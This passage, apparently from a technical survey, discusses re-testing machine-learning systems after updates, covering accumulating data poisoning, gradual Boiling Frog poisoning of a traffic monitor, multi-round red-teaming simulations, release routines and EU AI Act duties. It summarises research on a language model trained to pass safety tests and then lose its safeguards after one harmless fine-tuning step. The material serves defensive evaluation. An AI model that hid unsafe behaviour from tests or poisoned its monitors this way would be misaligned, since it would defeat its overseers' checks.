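These findings are consistent with the fading that Li and colleagues observed. Li and colleagues trained on clean images after the poisoned ones had left the training data, whereas Clarke and colleagues trained on both together. An operator who retrains on all old and new data is closer to the second case. New clean data from the same source could then strengthen old poison that previously had no noticeable effect. It is unclear how often this happens in practice, because Clarke and colleagues did not test a series of updates and used only the digit classifier and two small language models.

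A filter that inspects each batch separately can miss such poison, and so can a trial model trained on one batch alone, so the operator has to test a model trained on the full mixture. The operator won't know the trigger in advance but can vary features that distinguish one data source from another, such as names, templates and tags. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising these features before mixing sources, but have not tested whether this works.

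### Passing before an update and failing after it

A language model's safeguards may also fail to survive an update. A company may test a model for harmful answers and then fine-tune it on harmless company documents. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that tests of the original model's answers cannot guarantee how the updated model will behave.

They call a model aligned if it avoids every input–output pair on a list of forbidden ones, $\mathcal{O}$. For the alignment to be robust to an update set *V*, the model must still avoid those pairs after one training step, whatever the step size $\eta$:

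$$\theta^{+} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta; V)$$

The proof relies on different parameters being able to produce identical answers. For example, the model $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$ multiplies its input by two parameters in turn. A copy with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 1$ and a copy with $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 10$ both return *x* for every input, so no test of their answers can tell them apart.

One training step on the input 1 with the target 0, using squared error and a step size of 0.01, changes the two copies differently. In the first copy, both parameters fall to 0.99, so the model returns 0.98*x*. In the second, $w_1$ falls from 0.1 to 0 because its gradient is multiplied by the large $w_2$, so the model returns 0 for every input.

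In a larger network, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices, and anyone who can edit the parameters can replace them with $AW_1$ and $W_2A^{-1}$ for any invertible matrix *A*. This changes the gradients but leaves the product, and therefore every answer, the same. Bakman and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, some *A* makes the model give a chosen forbidden answer after one step on *V*. The number of forbidden answers an attacker can hide in a model this way can grow in proportion to the number of hidden units.

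The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. The matrix also depends on which update will follow. The result covers only tests of the model's answers before the update, so an operator can still apply the update and test the new model.

To build a language model with this weakness, Bakman and colleagues used a different method. They trained it to minimise

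$$L(\theta; X^{+},Y^{+}) + L\left(\theta - \eta\nabla_\theta L(\theta; V);\; X^{-},Y^{-}\right)$$

The first term rewards safe answers from the current model. The second rewards unsafe answers from the model after one simulated update step on *V*, a set of 32 harmless examples from the public instruction dataset Alpaca. Each training step therefore simulates the future update and adjusts the current parameters so that the update will make the model give unsafe answers.

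The table shows the share of safe answers to 500 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. Both models are versions of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters.

| One training step on | Ordinary model | Model built to fail |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| The 32 Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 8.5% |
| Other Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 9.4% |
| Dolly, another set of instructions | 98.7% | 22.3% |
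| School mathematics problems | 97.5% | 92.3% |

The same method produced models that began to give false answers or reveal supposedly deleted information after one harmless training step. The method depended on the step size, and it failed when Bakman and colleagues used steps a tenth as large to build and test a model.

Further harmless training did not restore the safeguard. With training on the original 32 Alpaca examples, the share of safe answers was 2.7% after 10 steps, 17.1% after 100 and 18.5% after 200. With training on other Alpaca examples, it recovered to 34.2% after 100 steps but was 31.7% after 200. A longer run might repair more of the damage, but an operator could not assume that an ordinary fine-tuning job would.

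### Deliberate traps and ordinary fine-tuning

Bakman and colleagues do not claim that standard training creates models that fail so suddenly. Their ordinary Llama model barely changed after one training step. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was less stable, and its share of safe answers on AdvBench fell from 85.2% to 78.6% after one training step on mathematics problems. On two other collections of harmful questions, the same step lowered that share by less than three percentage points.

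Longer fine-tuning can do more damage, even when nobody intends it. Bakman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which harmless but unusual examples weakened safeguards, and one in which overfitting a model to ten harmless examples was enough to jailbreak it. Operators should therefore expect ordinary fine-tuning to weaken safeguards somewhat, but a collapse after a single fine-tuning step would suggest tampering.

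The deliberate version matters most when one organisation supplies a model and another fine-tunes it. A dishonest supplier could include well-known safety tests in the first term of the training objective, so that the model passes them before the update. The customer can run a trial update before accepting the model, but the trial needs the same data and training settings as the planned update. A trial on mathematics problems would have made the Llama model in the table look safe. A model that passes the trial could still become unsafe after a later update on different data.

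### What to test again

The tests that an operator has to repeat depend on what changed:

| Change | Evasion | Backdoors | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on new data only | Build new attacks against the new version | Measure known triggers again; run scanners before the update as well as after | Repeat all safety tests on the updated model |
| Retraining on old and new data together | Build new attacks against the new version | Test the model trained on the full mixture, including features specific to each source | Repeat all safety tests, with and without special training instructions |
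| A new model from a supplier | Build new attacks | Run scanners, then repeat them after a trial update | Test before and after a trial update on the operator's own data |
| New instructions, filters or retrieved documents, with the same parameters | Attack the whole product again | Test known triggers if the change affects which inputs reach the model | Repeat the safety tests with the new settings |
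| A new detection threshold only | Repeat attacks that aim for a score below the threshold | Recalculate success rates from stored scores | Recalculate errors and refusals from stored scores |

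## Simulating several rounds of attack and retraining

A system can get steadily worse even if every update passes its tests, because declines too small to block a single release can add up over several. An attacker can exploit this by doing only a little damage in each round. To detect such effects, an evaluator has to run several consecutive rounds of retraining, with an attacker acting in each.

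### Poisoning a traffic monitor a little each week

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) poisoned a detector that monitors a large computer network for abnormal surges of traffic. The attacker wants to flood a victim with traffic later without raising an alarm. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) describes the experiments in full. They used records from Abilene, an American research network with 12 hubs and 144 routes between them.

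The detector uses principal component analysis, or PCA, which finds the directions in which data vary most. In Abilene, four directions account for most of the variation in traffic. The detector treats variation along these directions as normal and measures what is left over. If $x$ lists the traffic on every link, $c$ is the average and the columns of $V$ are the four directions, the detector raises an alarm when

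$$\left\|(I - VV^{\top})(x-c)\right\|^2 > Q$$

where $Q$ is a threshold set during training. Traffic patterns change, so the operator retrains the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing anything that raised an alarm.

The attacker sends harmless extra traffic, called chaff, along the route they plan to flood. In the most practical version, they see only the traffic on their own link and add chaff when that link is already busy. Traffic on the route then varies more, and PCA starts to treat this variation as normal. More of a later flood then counts as normal variation, and the remainder may not reach the threshold.

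Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. It missed 28% when chaff raised average traffic on the affected links by 10% in a single week. The attacker needed a sudden increase of about 18% to make the detector miss half.

Nelson also tested a gradual version, the Boiling Frog attack, in which the amount of chaff grows each week. When traffic on the attacked links grew by 5% a week, the detector missed half of the floods after three weeks. Three increases of 5% compound to about 16%, so the attacker saves little traffic in total. The gradual attack works because each week's chaff looks fairly normal to a detector trained on the previous week's. At growth rates of 5% or less, the detector removed only about 5% of the chaff before retraining. At 15% a week it removed much more at first, but after a month it had been trained on so much chaff that its removal rate fell to the same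 level.

At 2% a week, the detector missed more than half of the floods after ten weeks, so its miss rate rose by an average of about five percentage points a week. An operator who compared each version only with the one before could mistake that rise for ordinary variation. It would probably be even harder to see in an average over all 144 routes, because the attacker poisons just one.

Rubinstein and colleagues' defence, Antidote, replaces the usual measure of variation with one based on medians, which extreme values affect less. It sets the alarm threshold in a similar way. Against chaff added in a single week, it missed about half as many floods as the PCA detector. With growth of 1% or 2% a week, it still missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks. With faster growth, its miss rate rose for a few weeks and then fell as Antidote detected and removed more of the chaff, so a test that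 stopped at the peak would have missed the recovery.

The gradual attacks ran on simulated traffic. In the real six-month record, traffic changed so much that the PCA detector often performed poorly from one week to the next even without an attack. The chaff was also designed to fool PCA. The attacker with complete knowledge of the network did the most damage to the PCA detector and the least to Antidote, which suggests that the attack was poorly suited to Antidote. Nelson leaves open what an attack designed for Antidote could achieve.

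### Running the cycle as one experiment

Before the first round, the evaluator fixes the retraining rule, the monitor and its threshold, the delay before labels arrive, and the number of inputs that analysts can review. The evaluator also sets the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget per round, and sets aside test inputs that nobody will train on. The simulation then repeats these steps for each round *t*:

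1. Release version *t* and measure its accuracy on the clean test inputs.
2. Draw the round's ordinary inputs.
3. Let the attacker observe what a real one could observe, then act within the budget. The attacker may alter inputs, poison future training data or send traffic that misleads the monitor.
4. Run all the inputs through the whole system. Log every attack attempt, its result and every alarm.
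5. Send flagged inputs to simulated analysts, up to the review limit. Release their labels for training only after the delay.
6. Retrain if the rule requires it, and run the usual release tests. If the new version fails them, keep the old one.
7. Carry the parameters, the training data, the queue of unreviewed inputs and the attacker's knowledge into round *t* + 1.

These steps turn the loop of attack, data collection and update described earlier into an experiment. Step 7 distinguishes this experiment from a series of separate tests.

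The evaluator then repeats the simulation with the same ordinary inputs and one change at a time:

- With no attacker, any loss of performance comes from drift or from retraining itself. The PCA detector would have failed this control on the real Abilene record.
- With no retraining, the evaluator can see how much the updates help, or whether they do harm.
- With an attacker who repeats the first round's strategy, the evaluator can see how much adaptation adds. McFadden's hardened malware detectors looked almost invulnerable until the attacker learned a new strategy.

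*Adapting Under Fire* (2025), a study of network intrusion detection, tests the detector twice in each round, after the attacker adapts and again after the detector is retrained. Testing only after retraining would miss the harm done before it.

*The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026) runs three rounds of attacks on search agents, which are language models that answer questions by searching the web. One control keeps the defence fixed while the attacks evolve. Another test pairs attackers and defenders from different rounds, as in the matrix of versions and attacks described earlier. The third-round attacker lowered accuracy more than the first-round attacker against all three defenders, so the attacks had become stronger in general, not just against the latest defence.

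For chatbots, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes a round in which the attacking model trains twice and the defending model once. In each training job, the attacker writes 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful requests, or 3,072 prompts a round. The defender learns to prefer a short refusal to each harmful answer that an attack produced, and also trains on harmless requests so that it keeps answering them. It updates only when at least four successful attacks are available. The simulation should include rules like this because, if successes do not carry over between rounds, an attacker who succeeds three times a round will never trigger an update.

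### What to measure

Besides the attack success rate in each round, the evaluator should report cumulative harm. If $k_t$ attempts succeed in round *t* and $h$ is the average harm from one success, the cumulative harm over *T* rounds is

$$H = h\sum_{t=1}^{T} k_t$$

An attempt counts as a success only if it gets past the model, the monitor and any human review. If some successes do much more damage than others, the evaluator should add up the harm from each one instead of using an average.

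| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Time to detection | Time from the first success until the operator identifies the attack |
| Time to recovery | Time from the first success until the success rate returns to within a stated margin of its earlier level and stays there for a stated number of rounds |
| Clean-performance loss | Accuracy on ordinary inputs in the run without an attacker, minus accuracy in the run with one |
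| Operator's cost | Labels, analysts' hours and computation |
| Attacker's cost | Queries, poisoned data, computation and working time |

Some runs never recover, and leaving them out of the average recovery time makes a system look better than it is. If six of ten runs recover after two weeks and the other four are still failing when the simulation ends at week 20, the average over the recovered runs is two weeks. The evaluator should also report that 40% of runs had not recovered by week 20.

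Success rates should be reported for every round because the difference between two attacks can change. *NetGuise* (2026) disguises network traffic to stop a classifier from recognising it. The classifier's operator retrained it on disguised traffic from the latest round. After four rounds, NetGuise still succeeded 43.5% of the time, and its lead over an earlier attack had grown from 20.9 to 25.7 percentage points. A test before the first retraining would have understated that lead. The operator kept no disguised traffic from earlier rounds, so a test in which the attacker returns to an old disguise would also be useful.

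### Design choices that affect later rounds

In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) argue that making a classifier harder to evade can make it harder to repair. An attacker who gets past a very strict classifier has had to imitate legitimate inputs closely. A drift detector then detects nothing unusual, and retraining on the same features may not separate the attacks from legitimate inputs.

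Suppose that inputs have ten yes-or-no features, that legitimate inputs have all ten, and that malicious ones start with none. A strict classifier accepts only inputs with all ten, so a random guess gets through once in 1,024 tries, and any guess that does is identical to a legitimate input. A simple classifier that checks one feature accepts half of all guesses, but only one in 512 of the accepted guesses matches a legitimate input. The operator can block any of the others by retraining the classifier to check a feature that the attacker did not imitate.

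Sethi and colleagues measure this with adversarial margin density, the share of successful attacks that can still be detected because models trained on different features disagree about them. They train 50 linear classifiers, each on a random half of the features, and count an attack if at least 13 of them disagree with the majority. In one test, classifiers used mouse movements to tell people from bots. An ordinary classifier let through 99% of attacks, with a density of 14%. A strict one let through 88%, with a density of zero, so it stopped a few more attacks, but none of those that succeeded could be detected this way.

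They propose leaving some useful features out of the deployed classifier so that an attacker cannot learn their importance by probing it. For phishing pages, removing half the features lowered accuracy from 93.1% to 89.4%. Attacks still succeeded 99% of the time, but the density rose from 19% to 56%. Attacks fooled a second classifier, trained on the hidden features, only 47% of the time.

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, built a monitor on this idea. It raises an alarm when the visible and hidden classifiers disagree unusually often. The operator then labels 500 inputs and retrains if accuracy has fallen. In a simulated stream of 20,000 inputs, the attacker began probing after 1,000 and attacked after 10,000. The results for phishing pages were:

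| Method | Accuracy over the stream | Inputs labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 68.9% | 0% |
| Watch for inputs on which the classifier is uncertain | 68.5% | 0% |
| Hidden classifier, same features hidden after retraining | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| Hidden classifier, features divided again after retraining | 91.3% | 2.5% |
| Label every input | 93.8% | 100% |

The second method never raised an alarm, because the attacker had discarded any attack likely to make the classifier uncertain. The hidden classifier came close to the accuracy achieved with full labelling, using a small fraction of the labelling.

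Dividing the features again gave higher accuracy on three of four data sets. But each new division can move hidden features into the visible classifier, and Sethi and Kantardzic warn that an attacker could combine information from several attacks. A simulation with only one attack cannot measure this risk, so its results favour dividing the features again, even though that may be worse in the long run.

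Sethi and colleagues therefore want evaluators to measure accuracy along with how long a classifier delays an attack, how easily the operator can detect the attack and how quickly the system recovers. Their case against strict classifiers applies best to attackers who can use any input that gets through. A malware author, by contrast, needs a program that works, which limits how closely the program can imitate a benign one. Hiding features also gives little protection if attackers can buy the product and take it apart.

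### When repair beats a lower failure rate

The following invented example shows why success rates from one round can rank two systems wrongly. Attackers make 1,000 attempts a week against each. The operator of system A never repairs it, and 10% of attempts succeed every week. System B fails 20% of the time in the week a new attack appears. Its operator then repairs it, and it fails 2% of the time in all other weeks. With *m* new attacks a year, each in a different week, the yearly totals are

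$$H_A = 52 \times 100 = 5{,}200, \qquad H_B = 200m + 20(52-m) = 1{,}040 + 180m$$

| New attacks a year | Successes against A | Successes against B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5,200 | 2,120 |
| 23 | 5,200 | 5,180 |
| 24 | 5,200 | 5,360 |
| 30 | 5,200 | 6,440 |

System B is better than System A with up to 23 new attacks a year and worse with 24 or more. B would look five times as safe as A if tested in a week without a new attack, but half as safe if tested in a week with one.

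Recovery time matters as much as the number of attacks. If each repair took two weeks instead of one, B would become the worse system at 12 new attacks a year. Attackers may also make more attempts while an attack is working. If repairs took one week but attackers made 3,000 attempts in each week that B was vulnerable, B would become worse at eight new attacks a year. An evaluator who holds the number of attempts constant can therefore overstate the value of repair.

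Rubinstein's *Secure Learning and Learning for Security* presents a mathematical model of a related problem, in which a defender divides a security budget among possible routes of attack and can move it after seeing what attackers do. Over time, the attacker's profit approaches what it would have been against the best fixed division of the budget. This result supports repair as a strategy in the long run, but the defender could still suffer heavy losses in the early rounds.

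### What a simulation depends on

A defence can do well in simulation because the simulated attacker is weak. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) checks for this in detectors of coordinated influence campaigns. After training, it freezes each detector and trains new attackers against it, with the same budget but from three different starting points. For the full training method, which uses a varied set of simulated attackers in a chosen order, the highest miss rate was 23%. It was 37% when the order was random, 64% for a detector trained alongside only one kind of attacker, and 81% for one trained without an attacker that adapts. Evaluators can add the same check to the end of any simulation.

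The result can also depend on how much training the attacker gets. McFadden and colleagues hardened a malware detector over 15 rounds by training a new attacker against it each time. When every attacker got the same amount of training, the number of new evasive samples collapsed after five rounds, which made the detector look nearly impossible to evade. When they doubled the amount every five rounds, so that each of the last five rounds used four times as much as each of the first five, the attacker kept producing new samples to the end. An evaluator should therefore try several amounts of attacker training and report how much the attacker needs to keep succeeding.

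Long simulations take a lot of compute. The rounds in one run are not independent, because poison and repairs carry over, so a run of 12 rounds counts as only one observation. Simulating a year of monthly updates, with the main run and the two retraining controls performed ten times each, requires training the model 360 times. For a large language model, the evaluator may have to use a smaller model or fewer rounds, and a short simulation is most likely to miss slow attacks.

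Replaying historical data takes fewer resources, but past attackers cannot respond to the simulated defender. People wrote the malware in dated collections to evade the antivirus products of their day. If the evaluator installs a better detector in the simulation for March, the malware for April stays the same. Replay can therefore test a detector only against drift that has already happened.

Evaluators can combine the two approaches by taking ordinary inputs from historical records and generating attacks against each new version. Sethi and Kantardzic did something similar but assumed that legitimate inputs never change, which timestamped benign inputs would make unnecessary. An operator with records of a real attack can use them to check the simulation's settings. If the simulated system recovers in two days and the real one took three weeks, the simulation's label delay is probably too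 short or its review budget too large.

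## Tools, release procedures and legal duties

An operator who retrains every month needs a routine for deciding when to test, when to release and when to return to an earlier version. The operator of a language-model product needs one even more, because changing an instruction, a document or a tool takes minutes and no training. A simple routine attaches a record and a limit to each kind of change:

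| Change | What to log | What blocks the release |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Source, date and label history of each example | Examples of unknown origin; signs of a backdoor in a trial model |
| Parameters | Model file, code, training settings and previous version | Robust accuracy or flip rate outside its limit; a failure on any input that must pass |
| Instructions or filters | Full text and settings | Too many successful attacks, or too many refusals of harmless requests |
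| Retrieval index | Documents added and removed, with their sources | The product follows instructions planted in test documents too often |
| Tools and permissions | Actions the product can take, and their limits | An attack causes a forbidden action |

The limits for new parameters come from a paired comparison of the old and new versions. For every test, the operator should log the attack software version, the attacker's budget and the result for each input.

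Events such as a newly published attack, a drift alarm or a real incident call for a test even if the operator has not changed the system. With no release to block, the operator has to decide whether the current version can stay in use.

### Versioned data, signed files and staged release

The operator keeps a fixed copy of the training set for each model version. If analysts discover in June that poisoning began in March, the operator can use these copies to find every version trained on data from March onwards, remove the bad examples and retrain.

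Signing protects a model file between testing and deployment. The operator computes a cryptographic hash of the tested file and signs it with a private key. Before loading the file, the server recomputes the hash and checks it against the signature. The check fails if even one parameter has changed. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists signed files among the defences against tampering with models or software packages, and signed data sets among the defences against poisoning.

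A valid signature doesn't mean that the model is safe, because the operator may unknowingly have signed a model that learned a backdoor from poisoned data. Bakman and colleagues built a model that passes safety tests and fails after the next update. Signing helps if someone swaps the tested file for a model like this, but not if a dishonest supplier built in the weakness before signing the file.

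In a staged release, the new version takes over gradually. It can start in shadow mode, where it scores live inputs while the old version still makes the decisions. For a detector with two possible verdicts, every negative flip is a disagreement between the versions, so analysts can find the flips by labelling only the disagreements. If two malware detectors disagree on 0.5% of 10,000 daily apps, analysts have 50 apps to label each day.

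The new version can then decide a small share of inputs. This quickly reveals crashes and surges of false alarms, but new weaknesses take longer to appear. If the new version handles 1% of 10,000 daily inputs, an attack that makes up one input in 1,000 would reach it about once every ten days.

The operator should roll back an update if errors or successful attacks exceed a limit set in advance. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang count the lack of a way to roll back as a vulnerability in itself. But rolling back restores every weakness that the update repaired. In the image-classifier update from M3 to M5, it would protect 126 images but expose 144 again. If attackers are already using one of the old weaknesses, keeping the new version and adding a filter may be safer.

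After a poisoning attack, the previous version of the model may be poisoned too, so the operator has to return to a version trained entirely on data from before the attack. The operator also has to restore that version's threshold, instructions and filters, because it tested them together with the model's parameters.

### Lists of threats and scores for risk

Several public frameworks help operators decide which attacks to test. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue run by the American non-profit MITRE, describes techniques for attacking AI systems, with examples from real incidents and security exercises. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) assigns these techniques to the stages of machine learning operations (MLOps), the largely automated process of building, deploying and monitoring models. It also pairs the attacks with countermeasures.

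The survey covers ordinary security failures that studies of model robustness usually leave out. For example, it cites research by IBM's security team showing that someone with valid login details could poison training data on widely used commercial platforms. Such an attacker would not have to submit suspicious files and hope that analysts select them. An operator whose poisoning test assumes 10 bad apps a month should therefore also check who can write directly to the training set.

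NIST's 2025 taxonomy defines attacks by the attacker's goal and knowledge and by the stage at which they occur. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, point out that it leaves system owners to decide which risks matter most. Their own method ranks the risks for one system and one kind of attacker, such as a customer or an employee:

1. The owner answers questions about the system, how easily this attacker could reach it, and how much harm different failures would do. The answers on access and harm range from 0 to 1.
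2. A prepared table links each type of attack to the conditions it needs and the harm it can cause.
3. The software looks up success rates that researchers have published for similar attacks and systems.
4. It combines these into a risk score for each attack and ranks the results.

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six applications, including an email security system, and report that the rankings agreed well with experts' judgement. But the success rates come from other people's systems. If an operator retrains a model on new data and keeps the same architecture, most of the answers stay the same and so does the ranking, even if the update has made the model much easier to fool. FRAME can help an operator choose which attacks to run, but the operator still has to run them to find out how easily they fool the model.

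| Framework | What it provides | What the operator still has to measure or decide |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack techniques and real cases | How often each technique works on this system |
| NIST's taxonomy | Definitions of attacks, and defences | Which attacks matter most, and what result is acceptable |
| *Towards Secure MLOps* | Attacks and countermeasures for each stage | The pass mark for each approval step |
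| FRAME | Ranked risks for one system and attacker | The actual success rate against each version |

An operator who finds "data poisoning" listed in any of these frameworks still has to choose how many examples to poison, when the attack starts, how long it lasts and which inputs to test afterwards.

### Testing tools and automatic retraining

Free software exists for many of these tests, but much of it gets little maintenance. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, examined 28 projects on GitHub. On 21 January 2026, five were active, 22 had received no changes to their main code for 180 days, and the owner of one had closed it to changes. They estimate that half of such projects become inactive within about three years and five months, and only 30% are still active after five years. Most of the tools deal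 with evasion of deep-learning models, and fewer support language models.

An inactive tool may still work well, but it is more likely to lack recent attacks and may stop working when the operator updates other software. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording the exact versions of the tool and the software around it. An operator who has to change tools should run the new one on both the old and new models, to avoid mistaking a better attack for a drop in robustness.

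Defences can also be hard to reuse. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 35 published defences, including methods for privacy and fairness as well as robustness, and got 11 of them working in a common system. It then tested 700 combinations. How defences affected one another depended on the stage at which each was applied and on their order within a stage. An operator who adds a defence therefore has to test the whole combination again.

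Sharma and colleagues assume that if several threats together create a new kind of attack, combining the defences against each threat will counter it. That may be too optimistic, since an attacker facing a classifier and a drift detector can look for one change that evades both.

*Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow MLOps* (Bouras, Korontanis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that responds to attacks automatically. It uses Kubeflow, open-source software for running training and deployment, and stores the model's accuracy on clean data. If accuracy on incoming data falls more than 5% below that level, the system starts adversarial training from the current parameters, using projected gradient descent with 20 steps.

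In a test on handwritten digits, the strongest attack cut the original model's accuracy to 33.4%. After retraining with the same limit on changes, the model correctly classified 89.4% of images from the original attack and 83.3% of images from a new attack on the retrained model. Its accuracy without an attack was 98.8%.

These results provide little evidence about stronger attacks, because Bouras and colleagues attacked the models only with the fast gradient sign method, which changes the image in a single step. They did not test the retrained model with the 20-step attack they had used in training, which would probably have succeeded more often.

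The trigger for retraining is also a problem because measuring accuracy on incoming data requires correct labels, and Bouras and colleagues do not explain where these come from. In malware detection, waiting for labels could delay the alarm until weeks after the attack. An attacker who learned how the trigger worked could also cause retraining on purpose. Bouras and colleagues do not describe any comparison of the old and new versions before the new one takes over.

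### What the law requires after an update

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest rules for high-risk systems. These include stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and education, and AI built into certain regulated products, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An app store's malware detector would probably not count as high-risk.

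The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, security measures must prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples. A provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name, is unlikely to meet these requirements by testing only the first release. The article does not specify which attacks to test, what attack budget to use or what result counts as a pass, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

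Article 15 also requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes such feedback loops as one cause of drift. The jailbreak detector that labels its own training data has a loop of this kind.

Under *Article 43* of the EU AI Act, an update that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most stand-alone systems outside biometrics, the provider carries out this assessment itself. These rules follow the 2024 wording on the European Commission's page, and a 2026 law has since amended parts of the article.

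*Recital 128*, on the European Commission's website, gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may require reassessment. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. It is less clear whether this exemption covers new versions that engineers train and release each month, because the recital describes systems that adapt automatically.

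*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that anyone whose modification results in a high-risk system may become its legal provider. This can include companies that fine-tune somebody else's model.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The article does not set a schedule for repeating adversarial tests.

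None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for changing the rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems that follow the official standards will be presumed to comply with the matching requirements. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared, so providers still had no official standard for measuring robustness.

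In the United States, medical device manufacturers can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The agency reviews the plan along with the device and decides whether the manufacturer's proposed tests and pass marks are adequate. An update that follows the authorised plan needs no new application, but other updates may need one.

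Both the EU exemption and the American plans favour changes that a company can describe in advance. A company could plan its response to attacks it cannot yet describe, for example by specifying how it will add new attacks to the training data and which tests the retrained model must pass. A repair that needed a different architecture would be harder to fit into such a plan.

### The cost of testing every update

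Full testing can delay an urgent repair. The invented system described earlier faces 1,000 attempts a week, of which 20% succeed under a new attack and 2% after the repair. Each day of delay allows about 26 more successful attacks, so a three-day test allows about 77. If the repair has a hidden fault that raises the success rate from 2% to 3%, the fault allows 10 extra successes a week and takes almost eight weeks to do the same harm. Releasing the repair first and finishing the tests within a week or two would be better in this case. Releasing first would be worse if the hidden fault let attackers through most of the time, so some testing has to happen before release.

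Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, note from earlier research that thorough tests can require a lot of computation and that their results can become outdated when the model or its data change. They drew up 43 requirements for robustness audits and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. In 81% of the ratings, practitioners agreed or strongly agreed with the requirement. Nobody has yet tested whether the requirements improve real audits.

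Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a way to repeat only the tests that a change affects. Each result comes with a record of the exact system tested, a review date, sometimes a fixed expiry date, and a list of the parts on which it depends. When one of those parts changes, the effect depends on its importance to the result and on the size of the change:

| Importance of the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
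|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Result invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means that a person checks whether the result still holds. "Retest" means that the operator can rely on the old result for the system's current use until a deadline, but not to give the system more authority. An operator could release an urgent repair during that period. For the most serious risks, Srivastava suggests daily checks of warning signs, monthly tests of safeguards and a new authorisation at least every 90 days. If a safeguard fails a retest and nothing else prevents the harm, the system should stop.

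Srivastava demonstrates the proposal only on an invented customer-service agent and states that nobody has shown that it improves decisions. The table also relies on the operator to judge the size of a change, which is difficult for machine learning. In Bakman's experiment, a single seemingly harmless training step disabled the model's safeguards, yet an operator could easily have classed it as a patch. Operators should therefore run at least a short test after any change to the parameters. Srivastava's rules also do not account for many small changes adding up, and he advises operators to limit the total.

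A short test also needs enough attempts to support a decision. In Srivastava's example, a safeguard blocks all 25 forbidden refunds that testers try to make. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13.7%, above the 10% limit, so the test can't establish whether the safeguard meets that limit. With 36 attempts and no failures, the upper bound would have been just under 10%.

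For an urgent repair, the operator could spend a few hours testing the repaired system on the new attack, its variants, the inputs that must pass and a sample of harmless ones. A separate filter is often the safest first repair, because the operator can remove it without changing the model. The operator would then run the full set of adaptive attacks by a fixed date. If the repaired system failed those attacks or the date passed without a result, its approval would lapse, and the operator would have to roll back or switch off the affected function.
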